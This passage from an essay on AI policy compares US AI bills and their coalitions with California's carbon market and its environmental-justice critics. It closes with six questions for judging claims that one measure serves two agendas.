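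Weaker duties and a less hostile industry explain the second bill's passage better than the breadth of its coalition does, since the first bill's coalition was at least as broad. SB 53 also required less of its coalition partners than the Great American AI Act did. It protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, which people with little interest in extinction could support. It displaced only local rules on how developers of frontier models manage catastrophic risk, so nobody had to give up a law on discrimination. These differences suggest revising the hypothesis slightly, to say that writing a law strains a coalition most when one partner has to give something up for another to gain.

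A coalition needs even less common ground to agree on a criticism than to block a law. In November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. A safety researcher might sign because Anthropic is racing to build the systems it warns about, while an accelerationist might sign because they suspect the warnings help Anthropic win favorable rules. Their agreement could still embarrass the company, even though they would probably want opposite laws.

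### California's carbon market

The US bargains haven't become law, so nobody can yet measure what each side would gain from them. But California's carbon market has been running since 2013. It caps the state's greenhouse gas emissions and requires large polluters to hold a tradable permit for every ton they emit. Supporters presented it as good for both the climate and local air, since a factory that burns less fuel also releases less soot and nitrogen oxide.

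Environmental-justice groups, which campaign against pollution in poor and minority neighborhoods, disputed the second benefit. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, but soot mostly harms people nearby. If a refinery buys permits from a power plant 300 miles away instead of cutting its own emissions, the climate benefits just as much, but the refinery's neighbors breathe as much soot as before.

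Cushing and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon Trading, Co-Pollutants, and Environmental Equity*, found that 52% of regulated facilities emitted more greenhouse gas per year, on average, in 2013–2015, after trading began, than in 2011–2012. Neighborhoods where emissions of greenhouse gases and local pollutants rose had higher shares of poor residents and people of color than neighborhoods where greenhouse gas emissions fell.

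Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* Before 2013, the gap between disadvantaged and other communities in exposure to air pollution from regulated facilities had been widening. They estimated that the market then narrowed this gap by roughly 6–10% a year, depending on the pollutant.

Both results can be right because the two studies measure different things. Cushing and colleagues describe what happened near the facilities in the market's first three years, so their study is closer to what residents experienced. California's economy was recovering from a recession then, and some emissions would probably have risen without the market. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng tried to isolate the market's effect by comparing regulated facilities with unregulated ones, and they modeled where the wind carried the pollution.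 Their study is the better guide to what the market caused.

Even a shrinking gap can last a long time. If a disadvantaged neighborhood starts with 10 more units of pollution than others and the gap narrows by 8% a year, it still has about 6.6 more units after five years. The favorable result is also relative to having no market. Many environmental-justice groups wanted direct limits on the plants in their neighborhoods, and neither study tested whether such limits would have done more.

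That alternative became harder to pursue in 2017, when the legislature extended the market to 2030 and barred local air districts from setting their own carbon dioxide limits for facilities already in it. A companion law funded local air monitoring and required plans to clean up the worst-affected communities. Many environmental-justice groups opposed this deal. Like the signatories of the 2026 letter on AI, they were defending the power of a lower level of government to do more.

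### Questions for judging a synergy claim

These cases suggest six questions to ask when someone says that a measure serves both agendas.

1. What is the alternative? The Great American AI Act looks good next to having no federal law and much worse next to the state laws it would have frozen. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng's result likewise favors California's carbon market over no market, but not necessarily over direct limits on local pollution.

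2. Who writes the terms? Common Sense Media rejected the 2025 compromise partly because the senators hadn't consulted it about exemptions meant to help children. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act spent seven weeks revising their draft in response to comments, and won over some of its critics. It matters whose comments they used, though. Most of the supporters whom Trahan's office quoted work on AI policy or auditing.

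3. Who can leave, and would anyone notice? Blackburn's withdrawal helped sink the 2025 moratorium. California's environmental-justice groups also refused a deal, but the legislature extended the carbon market without them. A partner that can't stop or seriously damage a deal has little influence over it, however often the others praise its cause.

4. What do the partners drop first when money or votes run short? The UK institute kept loss of control and dropped bias. In the US, the layoff notices disappeared from the sponsors' announcement once they concentrated on advanced AI.

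5. When does each side get its share? The Great American AI Act would have given large developers up to a year to hire their first licensed auditor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which generally supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The same problem arose over an energy bill in November 2026, when environmental law scholars wrote in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that its harms would begin at once while its climate benefits were distant and uncertain. News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026) reported that the president signed a permitting law, apparently the same bill, on December 3.

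6. Will anyone measure each side's gains separately? Researchers could check the promise about California's air because facilities report their emissions and the census shows who lives nearby. Judging the UK institute's retreat from bias would take a similar count. An agency responsible for both agendas could publish its staff hours, tests and enforcement cases for each one.
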